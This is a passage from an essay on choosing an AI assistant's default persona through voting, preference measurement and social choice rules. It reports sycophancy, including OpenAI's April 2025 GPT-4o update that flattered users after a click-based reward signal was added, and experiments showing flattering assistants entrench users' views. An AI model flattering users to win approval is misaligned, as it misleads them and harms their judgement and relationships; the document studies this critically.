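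Ding and colleagues ran experiments using human labels for 20% of the comparisons and AI predictions for the rest. They gave double weight to a designated tenth of the simulated people and also favoured those whose preferences the AI predicted poorly. This closed 75% to 86% of the average gap in predicting preferences between a model trained only on AI labels and one trained only on true labels. The researchers picked the designated tenth at random, so the result shows that weights can steer a model towards a group, but not which groups deserve extra weight. Extra effort for people whose preferences are hard to predict is easy to defend, though, because its purpose is to make their preferences count equally.

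### Immediate wishes, considered wishes and interests

After choosing the voters and their weights, the developer still has to decide which of a voter's preferences to use. The job applicant whose cover letter has two spelling mistakes would enjoy a warm answer when they paste it in. A month and three rejections later, they may wish the assistant had been blunter. They also have an interest in getting a job, whatever tone they prefer.

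Preferences that people reveal by their behaviour, such as thumbs-up clicks, are the easiest to collect. But Gabriel (2020), writing about AI in general in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, identifies three problems with them. People sometimes prefer things that harm them, they have preferences about how others should live, and they adapt their preferences to what they think they can get.

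All three problems can arise with a default persona. In April 2025, OpenAI relied too heavily on short-term feedback, and its assistant flattered users. A voter might want a stern default because they think other people are too soft, so the ballot should ask people how they want the assistant to treat them personally. Someone used to assistants misreading their dialect may ask for very little. Kirk and colleagues warn that minorities may need to adapt technology more than other people do, which means more work for them.

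Gabriel next considers what people would want if they were rational and well informed. This would deal with the applicant who doesn't know that employers reject letters with spelling mistakes. But somebody has to correct the preferences that people express. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether people have "true" values behind their answers, and whether a developer could abuse such corrections to remove inconvenient feedback. For example, a developer that wants a warmer product could always claim that critics of warmth would change their minds if they thought about it.

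Letting users reflect on their own preferences is safer than doing it for them. The developer can ask users which persona they prefer, let them try several for a few weeks, and then ask again. When a user's two answers differ, the later one is usually the better guide, because by then the user has seen what the advice led to.

Later answers aren't always wiser, though. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) distinguishes learning what one wants from changing one's values, after which the new preferences needn't be any better informed than the old ones. Preferences can also adapt to an addictive environment. If people want more flattery after three months with a flattering assistant, their answers partly reflect the assistant's effect on them. Trying several personas reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

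Interests have the advantage of not depending on what people say, and Gabriel thinks there is fairly wide agreement on the core elements of well-being, such as health, education and social relationships. That agreement is enough to rule out a persona that encourages lonely people to drop their friends, but not to decide whether the assistant should be chatty. A developer who tries to choose a tone from people's "real" interests will mostly end up imposing its own taste, so interests are better used to limit the slate of personas than to overrule voters.

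### Whether preferences are the wrong target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that alignment should aim at the standards that fit an assistant's role rather than at preferences, just as a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. They base this on how developers collect preference data, which is typically by asking people which of two answers is more helpful, truthful or harmless. People are then judging the answers against a standard, so their choices are evidence about that standard and may differ from what they would want as users.

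An evaluator may mark a formal answer as the better example of professional writing and still prefer to get casual answers at home. Confusing that kind of judgment with a personal preference is common. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers, found that most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants, or that what they want in one context carries over to another. If a choice is hard, it helps the person understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It respects the person's deeper values, which can take priority over an immediate request, and lets those values develop without manipulation. It also respects other people, so it might talk someone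 out of harming others in anger.

Under one proposal, the people a system affects would negotiate its standards, and each should be able to accept the reasons for them. That is easier than agreeing on how to compare everyone's preferences on one scale, and it lets a minority block a harmful majority decision. For example, most users would enjoy a model that could generate copyrighted stories, but the standards might give copyright holders a veto.

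For the cover letter, the role view clearly implies that a good assistant should mention the spelling mistakes, but it gives much less guidance on manner, since an excellent human assistant may be brisk or gentle. The view is therefore a good basis for the fixed requirements and can rule out some bad candidates, but it will usually leave several personas to choose from. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that where a system has little effect on others, people can simply use systems that suit their own goals. This supports letting users change the persona, but it doesn't settle which persona to give those who don't.

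The main reply to the role view is that somebody has to choose the norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree, and say that society will have to decide collectively what a good assistant is. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) likewise argues that the principles should probably come from a fair process of social deliberation, and that people should actively endorse them. Both answers again raise the question of who takes part and how much each participant's view counts.

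Gabriel makes three proposals for finding fair principles. The first is to look for an overlapping consensus, meaning principles that people accept for different reasons. Gabriel's best example is human rights, but they don't help decide whether an assistant should use emoji. Broad agreement can also be shallow. Gabriel cites a study of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines that found convergence on five principles, including transparency and fairness, but substantial disagreement about what they meant. Private industry had written the largest share of the guidelines, and Africa, South and Central America, and Central Asia were poorly represented.

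The second proposal, John Rawls's veil of ignorance, is more useful for personas. It asks people to choose principles without knowing who they will turn out to be. In the earlier example, 40 of 100 users put blunt first, 35 warm and 25 neutral. Someone who could turn out to be any of them has a 60% chance of getting their least favourite persona if the default is blunt, 40% if it is warm, and zero if it is neutral, because nobody ranks neutral last. A cautious person would choose neutral, but someone who cares about how strongly people feel might not, since rankings don't record that.

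Gabriel's third proposal is a democratic process of voting and discussion, which can make principles legitimate because people have endorsed them. But Gabriel notes that someone must first decide who should be represented and how, so the process can't replace the choice of a population.

Written norms also leave a lot to the judgment of the people who apply them. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares these people to judges, who must interpret abstract principles and resolve conflicts between them. An evaluator who prioritizes reducing a patient's anxiety will choose different medical answers from one who prioritizes completeness. The paper argues that current methods allow too much of this discretion with too little scrutiny. Writing the norms down is still an improvement because, as *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues, the public can understand and debate a list of principles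 much more easily than thousands of choices by anonymous crowdworkers.

### Whether the company may simply choose

A company could argue that it should be free to choose its product's persona without a user vote, just as a soft drink maker chooses a flavor. The company pays for the assistant, is liable for it, and loses customers if it chooses badly. Some people also buy a product because its maker has a strong point of view.

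Letting companies choose the persona can also produce more variety than voting. Suppose three companies poll the same 100 users and each picks the persona that wins head-to-head contests. All three choose neutral, and 75 people get their second choice whichever company they use. If one company instead chooses blunt, one warm and one neutral, everyone can get their first choice by picking the company that offers it. In practice, people also choose an assistant for its abilities and price, or use the one that came with their phone or job, so competition between personas will never work this well.

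In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) examine when a developer's choice becomes illegitimate, focusing on coercion. If an assistant refuses to buy meat because its developer disapproves, they think the developer isn't coercing the user as long as the user can easily buy the meat in person or with another assistant. Likewise, a supermarket that sells only vegan food and a bowling club with a dress code don't coerce people who can go elsewhere. The answer changes if one assistant becomes the standard way to shop.

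By this test, a default persona is a mild case. A user who dislikes the tone can change a setting or switch to a rival, and a warm answer doesn't stop anyone from doing anything. But some users can't leave as easily as others. An office worker may have to use the assistant the company bought, and a claimant may have to use a benefits office's chatbot. And if all the large assistants adopt the same manner, switching achieves little. Steingrüber and Baum therefore recommend safeguards against monopolies and against AI systems that are too alike.

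There are objections besides coercion. *The Right to AI* (2025) bases its democratic argument on AI's influence over loans, political content and university admissions. A persona's tone has no such power by itself, so this argument applies more strongly to what an assistant will do than to how it talks. Gabriel similarly ties the demand for public justification to particular contexts where AI is deployed. The benefits office has to meet that demand, but a games company whose chatbot talks like a pirate probably doesn't. In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, Wielinga and Buijsman prefer arguments based on how people stand in relation to one another rather than on outcomes. On that view, there may be something wrong with a few hundred employees deciding how an assistant talks to hundreds of millions of people, even if they choose well.

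The better argument for letting users vote on a persona is that they know more than a company's staff about which tone suits them. This is plausible for emoji, but less so for the long-term effects of a very affectionate assistant. Defenders of democracy sometimes appeal instead to Condorcet's jury theorem, which, as Steingrüber and Baum point out, assumes that there is a right answer. If 101 people vote independently and each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right about 84% of the time, and the figure rises with more voters. For most questions about an assistant's manner, however, there is no right answer beyond what suits the users.

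Taking a vote doesn't automatically make the result legitimate. Steingrüber and Baum argue that the procedure itself needs justification, and people may reasonably reject its rules. They add that what everyone can agree on may be too little to guide the system. They favour combining expert judgement with public input, much as a vote within fixed requirements would.

Preference training doesn't count as public consent just because many people supply the data. In MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that neither RLHF nor a written constitution gives a model political legitimacy where people reasonably disagree about morality. Steingrüber and Baum answer that these are techniques for putting standards into a model, whether experts or the public choose those standards. On either view, a developer has to explain who chose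 the standards and why.

The more people an AI assistant reaches, and the harder it is for them to avoid, the greater its maker's duty to consult them should be. A start-up with 10,000 users can pick a persona it likes and tell users that it did. A company whose assistant reaches hundreds of millions of people, many of them through schools and employers, should let users vote, or at least publish whom it asked and how it weighed the answers.

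### Who sets the weights

Bachmann and colleagues want the public to decide how much weight each group gets as well, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advisers. Otherwise, they argue, the developer could use technical arguments to override what people asked for. But somebody has to appoint the council, and Whelan's objection applies to its members as much as to any other electorate.

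A developer who lets an AI model balance its users' preferences still influences the outcome by choosing the model. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) tested three models on cases where two people had to share one of five options, and gave the models each person's ratings. In the main test cases, one option had the highest total rating, but another was better for whichever person was less satisfied. The models differed in which options they favoured. When the request didn't say who should decide how to balance the two people, the models committed to a single option in 93% to 98% of cases. When the users said they wanted to make that trade-off themselves, the models almost always laid out the alternatives and asked them to choose.

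The developer can reduce the disagreement, though nobody can eliminate it. Before the vote, it should publish the population, the weights and the reasons for both. Afterwards, it should recalculate the result under the main alternatives. If the same persona wins each time, the dispute about weights doesn't affect the default. If the winner changes, as it does for countries P, Q and R, the developer should keep one vote per person unless it can give a reason for another weighting that the losing side could accept. People in Q, for example, are unlikely to accept that P should get more weight because its users send more messages.

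## Finding out what people want from the default

Someone who needs help with a cover letter might say in a survey that they want honest feedback, then pick the gentlest of three replies shown side by side. A developer has to choose how to measure preferences before it can count them, and that choice can change which persona wins.

### Clicks, comparisons and ratings

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are easy to collect, and they come from people with real tasks. But they come only from users who choose to give them, and they don't include a reason. A cook may approve of an answer because the recipe worked, despite hating the emoji. The cook also hasn't seen a plainer version, so the rating can't show which version they would have preferred.

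Comparing two answers solves both problems if the answers contain the same facts, but it shows only which answer someone prefers, not by how much. Ranking four answers is more efficient, since one ranking contains six comparisons, but it doesn't show how strong the preferences are either.

Ratings can record how strongly people like or dislike an answer. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected feedback on AI answers for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They asked people to place each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that participants didn't see. Ratings distinguish someone who found every answer awful from someone who found every answer excellent, even if both ranked them in the same order. But people use sliders differently, so one person's 70 may mean the same as another's 90. Rating also takes more thought than a simple choice,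 which adds noise.

All these methods also pick up features that the developer didn't mean to test. In PRISM, answers scored higher if they were longer, used numbered points or ended with a question, and lower if they refused the request or used phrases such as "As an AI". Together these features explained only 6% of the variation in scores, but that could still determine which of two closely matched personas scores higher.

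### Asking about traits and talking them over

Asking users in a survey whether an assistant should be warm, brief or formal is the easiest way to cover many traits, but people's general statements are a poor guide to what they choose. PRISM's participants rated the importance of various qualities before talking to any model, then explained their choices after each conversation. The two sets of answers were only weakly correlated, though the researchers note that the topics, models and task design may have contributed.

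Surveys also make people look more united than they are when they ask about qualities almost everyone wants. On a scale from 0 to 100, PRISM's participants rated the importance of factuality, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 on average. When asked whether a model should reflect their own values, they gave an average score of 54, and their answers varied widely.

Some of the researchers who had trained warm models to study their accuracy found a similar gap between what people say they want and what they choose. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 228 Americans to describe a personal problem and rate the kinds of support they would want, comparing support from a friend or relative with support from an AI. People wanted much more emotional support and validation from those close to them than from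 an AI, and about as much practical advice from either. A developer relying only on these ratings would build an assistant that focuses on practical advice.

The team then let another 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled assistants: one that affirmed the user's views, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. Asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the assistant that affirmed them. They tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

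Group deliberation gives people time to hear reasons and change their minds. It suits questions that involve a trade-off, such as how much accuracy to give up for a warmer tone, or how close an assistant should act towards a lonely user. It is probably less useful for deciding on emoji, because arguments will persuade few people to like them. Groups are also small and expensive, and a confident speaker can sway them. After the discussion, the participants' views may no longer resemble those of the millions of users who didn't take part.

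Some projects have combined features of surveys and deliberation. In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI (2023), about 1,000 Americans used an online platform called Polis to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals, but they didn't discuss them face to face. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* describes an OpenAI-funded process used to ask 500 Americans about the values behind their views on divisive requests, such as a user seeking advice about abortion. The institute reports that the process helped bridge disagreements. Both projects produced material about principles, which a developer would still have to turn into a manner of speaking.

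### How OpenAI misread its users in April 2025

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows how feedback from real users can mislead a developer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that during training, OpenAI scores each answer on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour.

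For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI hasn't published the weights, but a made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on clicks, while a flattering answer scores 6 on the primary signal and 9 on clicks.

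| Weight on clicks | Honest answer's total | Flattering answer's total | Answer that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 6.0 | Honest |
| 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 | Honest |
| 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 | Flattering |

The preferred answer changes once clicks make up more than a third of the total. Users' tastes are the same in every row.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new model to a small number of users and examined their clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage. These users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation that specifically tracked sycophancy. It released the update on the basis of the good results despite the testers' doubts, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

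The A/B test was a poor check because it measured much the same thing as the new training signal, which was whether people liked an answer soon after reading it. A model that got better at winning approval through flattery would also do better in the test. A developer needs at least one measure that the model can't improve simply by pleasing the user.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and started a full rollback on Monday. Afterwards OpenAI promised that problems with personality, reliability or deception could block a launch even when A/B results were good. It also planned an optional early test for users who want to give feedback. The test might catch some failures sooner, but volunteers are probably keener on the product than most people.

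OpenAI also said it would revise its feedback methods to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help if people tire of flattery. The experiments published since suggest that many don't, at least within a few weeks.

### People like flattery even when it harms them

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States for *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which a large online forum had judged them to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight turns.

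Participants rated the flattering replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality. They were also 13% more willing to return for similar advice than after critical replies from an AI, in the experiments that measured this. But flattery made them more convinced that they were right, by 25% in the live conversations and by 43% and 62% in the imagined disputes. It also made them less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 10% in the live conversations and by 21% and 28% in the imagined disputes.

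The higher-rated answer was worse for the user's relationships. Asking people whether an answer was fair wouldn't have solved the problem, because participants often described the flattering models as "objective" or "honest".

Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval, which may exaggerate the effect of flattery, because some of the difference could come from being criticised. They had no neutral version, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The follow-up by Ibrahim and colleagues added a neutral version, randomly assigning 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks.

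Over the three weeks, people kept finding the flattering assistant more helpful than the other two and kept feeling better after using it. They also felt increasingly understood by it, and that feeling grew faster than it did with the neutral assistant. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family.

On a different question, however, people with the flattering assistant rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact lower, at 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70 for people with the neutral one. They didn't spend less time with others, but they seem to have enjoyed it slightly less, perhaps because getting friends to understand them took more effort than getting the assistant to.

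This is a small difference on a measure the researchers had registered as exploratory, so it needs replication. The researchers also chose situations in which someone was considering something unwise, which made them more likely to find harm, and three weeks is too short to show what happens over a year. But the result raises doubts about OpenAI's plan to rely on long-term satisfaction. If a developer had asked these people every week how satisfied they were with their assistant, the flattering assistant would have scored highest every time, so a delayed survey has to ask about users' lives as well as the product.

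The harm came from endorsing what the user had done, and none of this is evidence against a warm tone. Cheng and colleagues presented the same verdicts in a warm, human style and a neutral, machine-like one, and found no significant difference in how right people felt or whether they would make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues gave all three assistants identical instructions on tone. A developer can therefore include warm personas among the options and exclude flattering ones, provided it checks that training hasn't made a warm candidate more agreeable, as it did several warm models in the accuracy experiments.

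### What OpenAI asked 1,000 people

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) studied a broader group than the users who click its feedback buttons. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, reviewed answers to requests where the ideal behaviour is debatable. Each person saw between 5 and 20 requests, ranked four answers to each, explained the ranking, and scored criteria for a good answer. A model had written three of the answers to represent different views of how best to respond, and the fourth came from GPT-4o.

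OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% measures how often people agree with the model, not how often they agree with one another. If 80% of people choose the answer the model ranks higher in every pair, two people picked at random will agree with each other only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The figure would also be 80% if everyone agreed with the model on four pairs out of five and disagreed with it on the fifth, but then people would agree with one another every time.

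Some of the agreement may also come from what the model had already learned about what people tend to like, rather than from the Spec. OpenAI notes that the Spec leaves room for interpretation and that earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how the model read it.

Participants had to be able to read English, although they could explain their choices in their own language. English readers in Japan or Chile may be more used to American ways of writing than their neighbours, so the sample could understate disagreement about manner. Reading in English also hides some of the choices a default involves, such as whether to address users as *tu* or *vous* in French, since English uses "you" for everybody.

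OpenAI tried two methods of turning the results into changes. In one, a model looked for patterns of disagreement, proposed new wording, and checked whether the new wording brought the model's rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher drafted changes after reading the responses, and a model judged whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed subtleties that the automated method missed, such as how people wanted an assistant to handle indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI didn't show participants the final proposals, so we don't know whether they would have agreed that the proposals reflected their views.

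OpenAI's staff then decided what to accept. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary, one adopted change clarified that the assistant may write political content for a broad audience whatever the topic, party or politician, as long as the content doesn't exploit the characteristics of particular people or groups. Many participants wanted political content tailored to particular audiences, which OpenAI rejected because it could be used to target individuals on a large scale. Many also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI agreed to in principle but postponed until it had better safeguards.

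Both refusals are defensible. Participants judged single answers and had no reason to think about millions of targeted messages or about children using the same product. But the refusals made the study a consultation, and the developer should call such an exercise that from the start. The study also provides little evidence about the default persona, because most of the requests concerned what an assistant should say on contested subjects. Empathy was one of about a dozen principles they covered.

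OpenAI's January 2026 successor, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues), focuses on people's reasons. The same participants rated criteria such as "present both sides" from −10 to +10. The sign showed whether an answer should meet or avoid the criterion, and the size showed how much the person cared. Participants could also add their own criteria. After cleaning, the collection contained about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests.

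The criteria are more useful than a ranking alone. If people prefer one answer about a break-up, a developer can see whether they liked its sympathy or its practical advice. The full set also records disagreements between participants. On a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked, while another wanted the Islamic context. A shorter version keeps at most four compatible criteria for each request. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views, so the full version is better for studying disagreement.

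In a follow-up, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the requests. A score based on the criteria predicted which answer an individual preferred in a little over 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. It matched the crowd's average order in about 75% of pairs. Averages are easier to predict because individual quirks and careless choices partly cancel out. The answers were also rewrites of one original, so many comparisons were probably close. Even so, a developer who reported only the crowd's order would make the participants look more united than they were.

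### How far people disagreed elsewhere

PRISM provides more direct evidence. It surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries, and 1,396 of them then talked with models from a set of 21 on subjects of their choice. In the US sample, when people saw the most popular model beside three others, they ranked it first 45% of the time. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but still less than half.

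These were whole models, which differed in knowledge and willingness to answer as well as in manner. The researchers also steered many conversations towards values and controversy, where they expected people to disagree. The 45% is therefore a reason to be wary of single defaults in general, but it doesn't measure how many people would reject a particular tone.

PRISM also shows that results depend heavily on who takes part. When the researchers drew random samples of 100 people, the top ten models were nearly tied, and a different sample could easily have produced a different winner. Choosing a model from men's ratings alone tended to leave other people worse off. All participants spoke English, as in OpenAI's study.

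For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in local languages, with nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four answers to each. The researchers had prepared two answers that represented opposing values and a third that balanced them. The fourth was a Llama model's ordinary answer. In all five countries, people's choices ranged widely between religious, traditional values and secular ones, and between security and self-expression.

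Ordinary answers from 21 models were much more alike. In English, they covered a range of values that included only 41% of people's preferences. This matters for any developer that asks a model for four answers and lets people choose. When the researchers did that, 60% to 80% of the sets had no answer reflecting traditional values, or none reflecting security. Someone who wanted such an answer would have had to pick the least bad one available, and the researchers would have recorded it as their preference.

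To get more varied answers, the researchers asked one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one security-focused answer rose from 30% to 53%. They used this technique to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers, so other researchers can measure disagreement directly.

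The same problem can affect a study of manner. If a developer asks a chatty model for four replies to the job applicant, all four may be chatty. In that case, the developer couldn't tell from people's choices how many wanted a blunt reply.

| Study | Participants | What they judged | Evidence on disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI (2023) | About 1,000 Americans | General principles | Broad agreement on most principles |
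| PRISM (2024) | 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries | Models' answers in their own conversations | In the US, the top model was first choice 45% of the time |
| Collective alignment (2025) | About 1,000 English readers in 19 countries | Four answers to each set request | 80% agreement with a model, no figure for agreement between people |
| Survey for Community Alignment (2025) | 15,000 people in five countries | Answers written to reflect different values | A wide spread within every country |

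People agree most when they judge broad principles and least when they choose between answers that differ substantially. A default persona consists of actual answers, so the last three studies are better examples of how to measure it. But a developer choosing a default needs to compare different manners of giving the same content, and none of those studies made that comparison.

### A study a developer could run

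A workable study could recruit 6,000 people, 600 in each of the assistant's ten most used languages. With 600 people, a percentage has a margin of error of about 4 points, compared with 10 points for 100 people. The developer can then weight the results by language to match whichever population it has decided to count. The developer should recruit people at random where possible, instead of inviting volunteers through the app, and include people who have stopped using the assistant.

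Participants should read and write in their own language. Native speakers should check each candidate persona, because a literal translation of a friendly English reply may sound childish or rude.

The slate might contain the four candidates already suggested: warm and short, warm and long, plain and short, plain and long. Each should first pass the fixed requirements, including tests for flattery. In the first session, each participant has a conversation of about eight turns with every candidate, in random order and under labels such as A and B. Some tasks should be the participant's own, so that the stakes are real, and the rest should be the same for everyone, so that choices can be compared. The shared tasks should include a user who is upset, one who is mistaken about a fact, and one who has treated somebody badly, because a pleasant manner is most likely to turn into flattery in these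 cases.

Participants then rank the four candidates based on whole conversations, because a joke that charms someone in the first reply may grate by the sixth. The developer should also repeat a few comparisons without announcing it. If two people have identical tastes but each accidentally picks the option they like less 10% of the time, they will agree only 82% of the time. Without the repeats, the developer would mistake those slips for differences in taste.

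The ranking doesn't show how strongly people care, so the developer should measure that separately. It could ask people how much it would bother them to use the persona they ranked last for a year. A firmer test is to give everyone 10 points to divide among warmth, length, formality, emoji and directness, so that nobody can rate everything as very important. The developer could also let people keep their favourite persona for the rest of the study if they complete an extra five-minute task. Someone who declines probably doesn't care much, though a busy parent may care and still decline. Only a separate group should get this offer, because it would interfere with random assignment.

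Next, the developer assigns everyone else at random to one of the four personas for four weeks of ordinary use. Letting people choose would spoil the comparison, since those who picked the warm persona might have been lonelier to begin with. After four weeks, participants try all four again under new labels and give a second ranking. They also answer questions about what happened outside the chat:

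- Did you act on the assistant's advice, and are you glad you did?
- Did it fail to tell you something you needed to know?
- How satisfied are you with your conversations with other people?
- If you discussed a quarrel with the assistant, have you tried to settle it?

People may favour the persona they have been using because it is familiar. Because the four groups are equal in size, this effect largely cancels out in the combined ranking if it is equally strong for every persona. The developer can check this by comparing each group's first and second rankings. The developer should be suspicious of a persona that gains support only among people who have used it and does them no measurable good. The developer should also follow up with people who drop out, since some may have left because they disliked the persona. In the three-week experiment, about 16% of those with an assistant dropped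 out.

Effects on people's lives are harder to detect than preferences. A study needs about 400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one in social satisfaction. The full sample, with 1,500 people per persona, is large enough, but the 150 per persona in each language are too few. The developer could therefore compare rankings by language but should look for harm across the whole sample.

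Before collecting any data, the developer should publish what it will do if the measures conflict. A sensible rule is that the second ranking counts instead of the first, and that a persona which leaves people measurably worse off than the others can't be chosen, however much they like it. Expert testers should also be able to delay the launch if they give their reasons in writing. In April 2025 OpenAI had no agreed rule and had to weigh its testers' unease against good numbers at the last minute.

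The cost is modest for a large company. At the £9 an hour that PRISM's participants received, paying 6,000 people for four hours each would cost £216,000, plus recruitment, translation and analysis. A start-up could run the same design in one language with a few hundred people, accept wider margins of error, and rely on published experiments for the risks it can't measure itself.

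## Choosing a voting rule

After people have ranked or rated the candidate personas, the developer needs a voting rule to turn their answers into one choice. With only two candidates, majority rule is enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule for two options that treats all voters equally, treats both options equally and always responds to extra support in the right direction. With three or more candidates, sensible rules can pick different winners, as they did with the blunt, neutral and warm personas.

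Suppose 100 people rank three personas, called Direct, Middle and Warm, that give the same advice in different tones.

| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | Direct | Middle | Warm |
| 35 | Warm | Middle | Direct |
| 23 | Middle | Warm | Direct |

### Four ways to count the same rankings

Under plurality, the persona with the most first choices wins, so Direct becomes the default with 42. Plurality is simple, but it ignores how people rank the personas below their first choice. The other 58 people all rank Direct last, so it would lose a head-to-head vote against either rival by 58 to 42.

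A runoff avoids that result. Direct and Warm have the most first choices, so they go through to a second count. The 23 people who like Middle best prefer Warm to Direct, and Warm wins by 58 to 42. But people prefer Middle to Warm by 65 to 35, and the runoff never compares those two because Middle has already dropped out. The rule makes sense if a default needs a large group of people who like it best. With a longer list of personas, an instant runoff removes the one with the fewest first choices, recounts, and repeats. It can also eliminate a popular compromise early.

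Under the Borda count, each voter gives a persona one point for every persona they rank below it. Middle gets 42 × 1 + 35 × 1 + 23 × 2 = 123 points, Warm gets 35 × 2 + 23 × 1 = 93, and Direct gets 42 × 2 = 84. This uses the whole ballot but treats every step down a ranking as equal, so a voter who loves Direct and can't stand either alternative still gives Middle a point.

Middle is also the Condorcet winner, which means it beats every other candidate in a head-to-head majority vote. It beats Direct by 58 to 42 and Warm by 65 to 35. A developer who chooses the Condorcet winner doesn't have to assume anything about the size of the steps, but this rule treats faint and passionate preferences alike, and sometimes there is no Condorcet winner.

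Borda and Condorcet argued about their methods in the eighteenth century, and the dispute is still open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* illustrates it with 21 voters and four candidates. Candidate C beats each of the others head-to-head, but beats B by only 11 to 10. B and C do equally well against A, and all 21 voters prefer B to D, while only 14 prefer C to D. Borda would elect B because of those margins, and Condorcet would elect C because a majority prefers it to B. For a default persona, Condorcet's argument seems stronger, because if the developer chose B, most users could point to a specific alternative they would rather have had. However, the choice between B and C hardly matters when the margin is one vote.

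### Adding strength of feeling

To account for how much people care, suppose the same 100 people also rate each persona from 0 to 10, and everyone in a group gives the same ratings.

| | Direct | Middle | Warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 people who prefer Direct | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 35 people who prefer Warm | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| 23 people who prefer Middle | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Average rating | 4.20 | 4.19 | 5.34 |
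| Rating from the least satisfied group | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Warm now has the highest average because the 23 people who prefer Middle like Warm nearly as much. Middle won every head-to-head vote but has the lowest average of the three, because it is a poor second choice for everyone else.

A developer could instead choose the persona whose lowest score from any group is highest. That rule selects Middle, because its lowest score is 2 and the lowest score for each of the others is 0. The philosopher John Rawls defended a similar principle for distributing basic goods in a society.

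Both rules assume that ratings mean the same thing from one person to the next, but in different ways. Comparing averages assumes that a one-point difference is worth the same to everybody. If each point from the people who prefer Direct stands for 30% more satisfaction than a point from anyone else, Direct's total rises from 420 to 546 and overtakes Warm's 534.

The worst-off rule needs equal levels, meaning that one person's 2 describes the same satisfaction as another's 2, but it doesn't need equal steps. Suppose the 42 are stern raters whose 0 means what other people mean by 4. Adding 4 to all their ratings doesn't change the order of the averages, because every persona gains the same amount. But the lowest ratings become 0 for Direct, 3 for Middle and 4 for Warm, so the worst-off rule now selects Warm.

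A common remedy is to stretch each person's ratings so that their favourite gets 10 and their least favourite gets 0. In the example, this changes nothing because all three groups already use the full scale. Stretching also treats everyone as having the same amount at stake, which isn't true of a sighted user and a blind user voting on emoji.

Developers can also use approval voting, a simpler method in which people tick every persona they find acceptable and the one with the most ticks wins. If everyone ticks the personas they rate 5 or higher, Warm wins with 58 ticks. If they tick those they rate 2 or higher, Middle wins with 100. The wording of the question can therefore change the winner. Warm may win if the question is "Which of these would you be happy with?", and Middle may win if it is "Which of these could you put up with?"

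### What Arrow's theorem rules out

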